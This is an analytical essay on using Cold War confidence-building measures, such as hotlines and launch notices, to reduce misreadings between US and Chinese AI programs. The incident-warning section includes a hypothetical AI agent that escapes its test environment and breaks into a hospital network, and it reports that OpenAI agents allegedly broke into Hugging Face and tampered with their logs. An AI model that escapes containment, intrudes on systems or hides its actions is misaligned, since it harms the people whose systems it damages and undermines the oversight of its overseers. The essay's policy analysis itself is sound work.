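# Cold War confidence-building measures as models for reducing misread signals between rival AI programs

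## How rivals misread AI programs, and what confidence-building measures can do about it

Confidence-building measures are steps rivals take to avoid misreading each other's intentions, either by sharing information or by following agreed rules of conduct. They do not themselves limit weapons or capabilities. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted several during the Cold War, including a direct line between their leaders, advance notice of missile launches, and rules for warships that met at sea. Researchers and diplomats have since proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI), and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

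These proposals address the risk that a government will mistake a rival's commercial AI development for a crash program, meaning a concentrated state-backed effort to reach decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. A small number of companies and institutes, the frontier developers, build the most capable AI models. They produce or improve each model in a training run, a computation that often lasts weeks or months and uses a very large number of specialised chips. From outside, commercial development and a crash program look much the same. A government that mistakes one for the other may speed up its own work for no good reason or try to sabotage its rival's.

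Assuming either the worst or the best about a rival is risky. In the late 1950s, American officials thought the Soviet Union had far more missiles than it did. In the 1970s and 1980s, Western intelligence failed to uncover an enormous Soviet biological weapons program.

### What one state can see of another's program

Data centers are the largest physical trace of an AI program. Satellite images show the halls, substations and cooling plant, but not what the chips are computing. A new site may answer customers' questions, train the next commercial model or house a state project, and it may do more than one of these in the same month. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a government compound for building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be easy to observe by satellite and would inevitably alarm China.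 They are probably right about a remote compound. A crash program that rented space in commercial data centers would be much harder to identify, which gives rivals some reason to suspect every such data center.

Chip purchases are just as hard to interpret. A Chinese company that buys more chips than it needs this year may be supplying a state effort, or it may be stockpiling, as any company would when a foreign government keeps threatening to cut off its supply. Companies short of computing power tend to hoard chips, and Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that the heads of China's top laboratories had been vocal about their shortage.

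In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he correctly told Stalin in a letter that this pointed to a bomb project. His inference worked because physicists had no commercial motive to stop publishing. AI developers do have commercial reasons for secrecy, so their silence is weaker evidence of a government program. In an article translated for the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a writer for the Chinese business outlet Founder Park predicts that AI companies will grow steadily more opaque to prevent leaks, and his explanation doesn't involve any government.

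A sudden release shows outsiders that a developer was further along than they thought, and may make them wonder what it has still not released. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot AI of Beijing released a model that people compared with the best American systems. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions against any developer that had stolen intellectual property, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. But companies also release models without warning to win customers and impress investors.

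Rhetoric can mislead a rival about a program's aims. A White House spokesperson told the same newspaper that the administration meant to "widen the gap between America and the rest of the world", which could describe either industrial policy or a crash program. Conciliatory statements are not necessarily received better. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for a global slowdown of AI development and wrote that it would require cooperation with China. In the same essay he called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger and asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), China's state-run Global Times described the essay as in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how the two countries were supposed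 to cooperate on safety if the United States was restricting China's computing power at the same time.

Intrusions are also hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. The White House did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the activity in its memo, the Los Angeles Times noted. US security agencies renewed the charge in September, and China's Commerce Ministry replied, in WYSO's account, that many AI companies use distillation. A company that wants a cheap product would use it, and so would a state in a hurry to close a gap. Break-ins to a developer's own network are even harder to interpret, because access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage, and the victim cannot tell which the intruder intends.

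The common cause of such misreadings is that AI is general-purpose. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) observe in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that having the technology does not predict how its owner intends to use it, and that owners can lie more easily when the technology offers little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

Even a lack of alarming evidence can feed suspicion. Chinese companies, with official encouragement, have concentrated on putting AI to work in factories and services, and have talked less than American ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a model that could do any intellectual task a human can. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that many people in Washington cannot believe China is not pursuing AGI too, and wonder, "is that a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains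 somewhere?" Most insiders, the newspaper found, take the Chinese emphasis at face value. The public record fits both views, and also a third from Remler, that China is behind because it lacks the computing power and presents its focus on applications as a virtue.

### The reaction to Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Some of these abilities came from general improvements, without Anthropic deliberately training for them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave selected organizations access for defensive work.

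U.S. officials were alarmed. That same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Twelve days after the announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using the model.

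An analyst in Beijing would find this sequence disturbing. An American company builds something close to a cyberweapon, withholds it, apparently at its government's request, and shares it with the American and British governments. Within two weeks, an American spy agency has it. Each step also has a less alarming explanation. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court, and a government would be unlikely to treat a national champion this way. Axios could not establish what the NSA did with the model, and other organizations with access mostly used it to look for security holes in their own systems.

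Chinese observers disagreed about the restricted release. Li Yan, an official at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-affiliated think tank, saw it as an exclusive club meant to preserve American leadership. Li (2026) concluded in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that independent technology had become a matter of fundamental national interest for China. The commentary that ChinaTalk collected in the first days was much less geopolitical. A columnist at the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision as caution. The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart accepted the safety concern but also saw a pricing strategy aimed at a stock market listing. The Founder Park article compared the business model to collecting protection money. Observers could not determine from the public record which of these readings was right.

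Officials in Beijing were still concerned well after the spring. Unnamed people told The Business Times that by August officials there saw models like Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, called Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber risks to Chinese infrastructure.

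A single request for access to an AI model was enough to alarm US officials. At a closed meeting in Singapore, part of a Track II dialogue (talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments), a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to the company's Mythos model, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, summarising a New York Times story, reports that the request alarmed officials at the National Security Council and that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved it. They may have been right, but a government would ask for Mythos whether it wanted to attack American networks or to patch its own before someone else attacked them.

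This does not prove that Beijing misread the situation. Mythos can find the weaknesses that Chinese officials worry about, and, if Axios' sources are right, an American intelligence agency has it. It remains unclear whether the model is a product that turned out to be dangerous or a step in a state's plan, and the two governments had very little information about this except each other's worst interpretation. Their shared fright did at least revive talks about an emergency channel.

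### From misreading to acceleration or sabotage

In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, whose response then makes both less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most dangerous when attack has the advantage over defence and neither side can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart in AI, but whether AI favours attack is less settled. Hendrycks and colleagues think it often does, at least when hackers target power grids and water systems that operators are slow to patch.

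The most common response to a threatening rival is to go faster. Li's demand for self-reliance is one example. Another is President Trump's remark in July 2026, quoted in The Business Times, that he did not want to restrict American companies so much that "we come in second to China". Each capital will treat the other's statement as evidence of a race. Individual engineers can reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) gives a translation of a September post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu wrote that slacking off would achieve nothing because other companies' models would advance anyway, and that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". His post shows how someone who dislikes the race can still take part in it, but he was writing about competing companies and his own career, so it isn't evidence of Chinese state policy.

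Sabotage is the more dangerous response, but Hendrycks and colleagues make a strategic argument for it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They argue that if a rival pursuing an all-out project loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain a monopoly on power. A state that wants to survive therefore has good reason to disable the project before it finishes. It could covertly degrade training runs, mount open cyberattacks, or, as a last resort, strike data centers with missiles. In their view, every power can foresee this, so none dares to make an outright bid for dominance. They hold that this already describes the leading AI powers, and they point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

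The argument depends heavily on the saboteur's ability to tell crash programs from ordinary ones. A threat deters a crash program only if the state making it attacks crash programs and leaves ordinary ones alone, and the signals described above do not allow that distinction with any confidence. A state that acts on them will sometimes attack a company that was building a better chatbot. The victim then has strong reason to hide its next project and to suspect the worst of whoever attacked it, and may well suspect another attack the next time a software fault causes a training run to fail.

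*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if the leading projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, "a dangerously unstable situation". Better security at the laboratories, which nearly everyone recommends, would therefore remove a frightened government's less violent options.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that states must work to keep the standoff stable. They want states to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and allow some transparency into them. They classify these steps as deterrence, but telling a rival what you would regard as an attack, and letting it see enough not to fear one, are confidence-building measures.

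### Able Archer 83

The standard Cold War example of a misread signal is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise held in November 1983. Headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, as they did every year, but this time they also tried new message formats and kept periods of radio silence. They fired nothing and moved few troops. Tensions were already high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany. Since 1981, Soviet intelligence had also been running Operation RYAN, which required officers abroad to collect signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, such as lights burning late in government ministries. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence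 chief of the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response, and the exercise ended on schedule.

The evidence does not prove that the Able Archer exercise nearly caused a nuclear war, because assessments of how frightened Soviet leaders were disagree. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that those leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a hair trigger, but the government did not declassify its report until 2015. The historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that there had been no war scare among the top leadership.

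The case is stronger evidence of how watching for an attack can mislead. Intelligence officers ordered to find preparations for an attack will find some, because lights on late at a ministry could mean either war planning or too much ordinary work. Oleg Gordievsky, a Soviet intelligence officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues sent Moscow warning signs they did not believe. Analysts who count a rival's data centers and chip shipments face the same temptation to report what they were told to look for. American officials took years to form a view of what Moscow had thought, and then disagreed about it.

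### What counts as a confidence-building measure

Confidence-building measures existed before the term did. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas traces the term's entry into diplomatic language to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In that agreement, 35 states agreed to announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them, all on a voluntary basis. According to Puscas, such measures are meant to correct inaccurate perceptions, avoid misunderstandings or make further cooperation possible.

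Unlike confidence-building measures, arms control limits what a state may have or build. Verification is checking whether the state complies. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would be arms control, and inspections to see whether anyone had exceeded the cap would be verification. A promise to notify the other side before starting a very large training run, with no cap on its size, would be a confidence-building measure. In practice, the categories overlap. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made European confidence-building measures verifiable, and Puscas includes a class of "constraint" measures, such as the 1999 Vienna Document's limits on how often states may hold very large exercises, which restrict what armies do but not their size.

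Because these measures limit so little, they are easy to agree on and easy to abandon. OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on the subject in 2023, and Shoker and colleagues from the two institutions later noted that the measures have no legal force, need no vote in Congress and leave a state free to withdraw in protest at a competitor's behaviour. That freedom is part of what makes a state's continued participation informative. Puscas finds that states come to expect compliance even with voluntary arrangements, and that they react sternly when someone abruptly drops a long-standing practice.

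Confidence-building measures cannot ease fears that are justified. If a rival really is running a crash program, accurate information will increase tension. Shoker and colleagues also point out that states will join only if they interpret the risks in the same way. Finally, the Cold War measures were arrangements between governments, while private companies now build most frontier models and hold most of the information worth sharing.

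### When a message reassures

A state with a hidden crash program wants its rival to stay calm, so it too will send reassuring messages. A message should therefore reassure the rival only if a state with a hidden program is less likely to send it than a state without one. Declarations of peaceful intent mostly fail this test because the sender gives up nothing by making them.

An illustrative example shows how much turns on the difference. Nobody has measured these numbers. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is running a crash program at 20%. Suppose also that an ordinary program would send advance notice of a large training run 90% of the time, and a crash program 60% of the time, because sometimes it would rather keep quiet. Separately, imagine a site visit that 90% of ordinary programs would pass cleanly and only 10% of crash programs. Out of 100 such rivals, 80 would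 be ordinary and 20 would not:

| What the government observes | Ordinary programs | Crash programs | Chance of a crash program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice arrives | 72 | 12 | 12 in 84, about 14% |
| No notice arrives | 8 | 8 | 8 in 16, or 50% |
| Site visit is clean | 72 | 2 | 2 in 74, about 3% |
| Site visit is not clean | 8 | 18 | 18 in 26, about 69% |

Bayes' rule gives the same results when the starting odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods. The starting odds of a crash program are 1 to 4. A crash program is two-thirds as likely as an ordinary one to send notice (60% against 90%), so a notice lowers the odds to 1 to 6. A crash program is one-ninth as likely to have a clean visit (10% against 90%), so a clean visit alone lowers the starting odds to 1 to 36. If crash programs also sent notice 90% of the time, the ratio would be one and the estimate would stay at 20%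 however many notices arrived.

A missing notice raises the estimate by thirty points, while a notice lowers it by only six, even though half of the silent programs in the table are innocent and merely failed to send one. If officials run a notification scheme carelessly, it could frighten people more often than it calms them. The effect also depends on how suspicious a government is at the start. One that begins at 50% will still be at 40% after a notice, but at 10% after a clean visit.

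The 60% is also unlikely to stay constant. Once notices begin to reassure rivals, a state with something to hide has more reason to send them, so the scheme's success erodes its value. Visits are more reliable because a state running a crash program would have to fake or conceal physical things in front of trained people, although it could still keep its real work at an undeclared site. But visitors who see enough to be reassured may also learn secrets or identify targets.

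## Hotlines and the US-China AI incident channel

A hotline reveals much less than a site visit, because each government chooses every word it sends. It can still correct a dangerous mistake within minutes if someone at the other end reads the message and believes it. Washington and Moscow kept their hotlines working even when relations were very bad, but the one Washington and Beijing have had since 1998 failed to help in several crises.

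### The Washington-Moscow link

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on one reason for the delay. Dobrynin said that a runner collected the embassy's telegrams, and the diplomats could only pray that he would go straight to the Western Union office without stopping to chat with some girl.

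The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it that August. The link was a pair of teleprinters, machines that typed out incoming text, not the red telephone usually shown in films. Its main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiving side translated. Officials preferred text because leaders on the telephone have to answer at once, through an interpreter, and may misjudge a tone of voice or say something they have not thought through. A written message gives them time to consult their advisers and leaves both sides with a record of the exact words.

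Washington and Moscow first used the hotline in a crisis on June 5, 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson. The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and American aircraft took off from a carrier to investigate. Soviet ships were watching the American fleet, so Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline where the aircraft were going and why, so that nobody in Moscow would think the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action unless Israel halted its advance in Syria, and Johnson sent the fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

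In the Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and to do what it could to make the weapon harmless. Each also promised to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk. They agreed to use the hotline for urgent messages of this kind.

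In 2024, Ruhl proposed that the United States and China sign an AI version of the 1971 agreement that would also cover notice of major training runs. The two countries could open a new hotline for incidents involving civilian and military AI, or agree to discuss such incidents on existing lines. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the Chinese military to know that the drone's actions are unintended. Ruhl admits that nobody can measure how well hotlines work, because governments classify most crisis messages and there is no way to see how a crisis would have gone without a hotline.

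### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Leaders seldom need a crisis line, so it can go unused for years. In 1983 a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a more active channel, with centers in Washington and Moscow that would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, exchange information about actions the other side might misread, and discuss doctrine and forces.

The September 1987 agreement was much narrower. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) cites CIA reports that American negotiators suggested additional roles, such as giving notice of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted on limiting the centers to nuclear matters. The Americans put their center in the State Department and the Soviets put theirs in the Ministry of Defense. Their main job became passing on the notifications that treaties required. Staff at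 the American center translate each incoming message immediately and send it to the agencies that need it. Every two hours, the operators check that a person answers at the other end. Negotiators agree on the notification formats in advance, so a duty officer can send a notification without asking a minister.

The centers can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the center to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

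Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar operators saw a Norwegian research rocket and could not identify it. Norway had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand, but the notice never reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that the danger was great. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. It probably would have had a better chance, since the center was inside the Defense Ministry. But the notice was lost within the Russian government, and a better line between governments does not fix that kind of failure.

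After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most contact between the two governments stopped, but the centers kept operating. That year the United States sent 1,182 notifications under New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Both figures were higher than in 2021. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, and the United States alone kept sending notifications until June. As of October 2023, both sides still exchanged missile launch notices and daily test messages. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) still described the centers as an open, round-the-clock channel in November 2026. She recommends them as a model for AI, provided that Trump and Xi avoid the centers' limitations.

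One of those limitations is that the American center's traffic depends on agreements. In 2022 it exchanged roughly 5,000 notifications with all its partners, and only 12 were service or miscellaneous messages. Nearly all the rest were made under various agreements, and they gave staff on both sides a reason to be at their desks. The United States and China have no AI treaty that calls for such notifications, so the operators of an AI line would need some other reason to write to each other. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also concede that a large number of notifications does not by itself prove that the risk of war fell.

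### The US-China lines of 1998 and 2008

The United States and China set up a hotline between their capitals in 1998 and added a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries in 2008. In July 2026, Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reviewed the record of both lines in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They report that calls on the first line went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The defense line lay dormant in 2022, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, although China did not formally suspend it either time. Even when relations are good, a call on the defense line requires 48 hours' notice.

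Elmgren and Koh think China left the defense line unused in 2022 as part of a broader signal of displeasure. Gottemoeller and Zhukov add that the Chinese government is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above, which would make it hard for a duty officer to answer a call. Chinese diplomats also object on principle. In a 2023 paper on nuclear risks, they put crisis prevention ahead of crisis control and said it was hypocritical to create crises while calling for risk reduction. By that reasoning, an American official who wants a crisis line so that US ships can sail more safely past the Chinese coast is asking China to make a provocation less risky for the United States.

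The defense line apparently worked in 2020. That autumn, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack around the US presidential election. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly called his Chinese counterpart and told him, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Milley told the Senate the following year that intelligence had led him to believe the Chinese were worried and that he had been trying to calm them. There is no way to know how much the call helped.

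Milley's 2020 call shows that Chinese officers will take a call when it suits them. He was offering reassurance when Beijing had no new grievance and both sides had time to arrange the call. In 1999 and 2001, China had just suffered deaths that it blamed on the United States, and answering would have meant listening to American explanations. If an American AI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction) damaged a Chinese hospital, Beijing's position would be much closer to that of 1999 than that of 2020.

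### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them the previous November. Accounts of what went wrong differ. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds the American delegation too generalist as well, and says the channel lapsed mainly because neither side staffed it with institutions that could test frontier models and had authority over them. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington saw them as a specialised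 channel for managing AI risk. The change of American president may be enough to explain the lapse, since the new president had no attachment to his predecessor's project.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not create a hotline or a procedure to support it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years after their Geneva dialogue without holding another official dialogue on AI.

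Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The following week, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The US government took longer to put anything in writing. Over the summer, officials met on the sidelines of other events. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, met China's science and technology minister at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

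The AI incident channel grew out of an American proposal made before Xi's visit to Washington in September. When Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, US officials suggested a dialogue through which each side would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a recurring dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

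The two governments used different names for the incident channel when they announced it. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The difference is small, and the sentences otherwise match closely, but operators who have to agree on what counts as an incident will start from different terms.

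Progress since September has been modest. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a November speech the two countries "are establishing" a direct channel for prompt warnings, so the channel was evidently unfinished. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not conduct major military actions on its own.

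That goes further than the Lima statement, if both sides mean it. The Chinese version was vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese Foreign Ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Chinese officials also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. None of these accounts gives an opening date for the incident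 channel.

The G20 summit in Miami has not yet taken place. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) gives its dates as December 14 and 15 and describes an American effort to narrow the agenda to economic priorities. Trump and Xi expect to meet there and still have to settle tariffs and their trade truce.

### What is public about the channel

The public statements establish that the channel is bilateral and for incidents. They do not include a notification threshold, the severity above which one side must tell the other about an incident. They also do not specify which offices are at each end, their hours, the languages they use, or how soon a message should follow an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, made much the same complaint in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, writing that nobody knows whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled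 intrusion or a market crash would count, or "who sits at each end".

Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government-funded broadcaster, had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a message whenever an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

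Under Triolo's test, operators could expect to use the channel regularly, given how often agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. Under Chan's, they might wait years for their first real message and then have to handle it during a severe crisis. But Triolo's lower threshold would also require companies and governments to admit incidents to a rival fairly often, and they may start leaving things out.

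It is also unclear who would staff the channel. Bessent has led the talks, but Asia Society points out that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his staff is small. The American government's main testers of frontier models work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot compel companies to do anything. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director after four days. In China, responsibility is split among the Cyberspace Administration and several ministries, and Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026) notes that many of the most skilled Chinese evaluators work at private institutes with no power to demand access to a company's models.

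### The IAPS design

Elmgren and Koh's design, published two months before the September agreement, remains one of the more detailed public proposals. They propose a bilateral US-China channel for sharing technical facts about incidents that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and the theft or misuse of models by non-state actors. Participation would be voluntary, and neither side would use the channel to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

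One proposal would place the US-China AI incident channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually the first to be cut off in a political dispute. The State Department could lead for the United States, since it already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supplied technical knowledge. The director could come from the State Department and the deputy from CAISI, much as the nuclear center has a diplomat in charge and a military officer as deputy. China could pair its Foreign Ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, or put the Cyberspace Administration in charge so that messages reach technical staff sooner.

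Of the design's parts, routine exchanges most directly address what went wrong in 1999 and 2022. Officials who write to each other every week about small matters know the format, the vocabulary and each other's names, and they would quickly notice if the replies stopped. In September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also proposed a standing dialogue. But routine alone would not force Beijing to keep answering. China cancelled several regular military dialogues over the Pelosi visit, and civilian officials take orders from the same leadership.

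The definition of an incident covers only discrete events in which an AI system endangers life or property in a way that requires "an urgent large-scale response". It excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse. "Clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" go to other channels, which makes sense in principle because a government will not report its own attack. But when an intrusion begins, the victim does not know whether a state is behind it, and that is what it most wants to find out. The channel would therefore have to accept messages about incidents that may later prove to be outside its scope.

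Elmgren and Koh accept that neither country has a mature system for collecting reports from its own companies. They argue for starting a line anyway, because waiting could take too long and a voluntary line costs very little. They seem right about the cost, but officials may point to an untested line as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

### One warning, step by step

Suppose an American developer tests an AI agent over a weekend. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu and knocks out the patient records. Nobody ordered this, but Chinese security staff see an intrusion from American servers. The following has to happen for a warning from Washington to reach them.

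1. Engineers at the company notice the intrusion and trace it to their own agent. This can take days, particularly over a weekend or if the agent has tampered with its logs, as OpenAI's agents reportedly did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack ran from July 11 to 13 and the victim disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

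2. The company decides to tell the government. Its lawyers will want to know about liability first. Speakers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defined an incident report at a workshop in May, in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), as a formal notification to a designated government authority. No US federal law requires one, Delo reports, and the accord that AI companies signed with the White House sets no deadlines. California gives developers 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and its law says nothing about Beijing.

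3. An official in Washington receives the report and understands it. If the company calls CAISI, somebody there has to be on duty and has to know whom to call next. If it calls a cybersecurity agency, the staff may treat the matter as an ordinary breach.

4. The government decides whether to warn China. Intelligence officers may object that the warning would reveal a software weakness they would rather keep, or that Chinese officials will use the admission as propaganda. With no agreed threshold, this argument starts from nothing each time, and it may go all the way up to the president.

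5. Someone writes, translates and sends the message. With a prepared form and a staffed line this might take less than an hour. Over the existing defense line, the 48 hours' notice alone would use up two days.

6. The office in Beijing passes the message on. A diplomat who does not understand it has to find a technical colleague who does, and that colleague has to reach both the hospital's defenders and the officials who advise the leadership. The Norwegian rocket notice of 1995 got lost at this stage.

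7. Chinese officials decide whether they believe it. By now they may have spent a week investigating what looks like an American attack, and some of them may have already told their superiors that it was one.

Delays in the other direction would probably occur at different points. The Chinese government has more power over its companies, and its cybersecurity rules already require operators to report serious incidents within hours. But those rules cover attacks on an operator's own network better than harm its AI does abroad, and a Chinese official would probably need approval from much higher up before admitting anything to Washington.

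Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. The list of steps supports his point, because the first two happen before either government knows there is anything to send. A faster connection would shorten only the fifth.

### Limits of the nuclear comparison

The 1971 agreement covered weapons that the Soviet and American armed forces owned. An officer who lost control of one reported up a chain of command that ended with the person at the hotline. A frontier AI developer has no such chain of command. Its managers may learn about damage caused by their system from the victim or the press, and they will have commercial reasons to describe it as minor. A government that relays the company's first account may later have to correct it, which would make its next message less believable.

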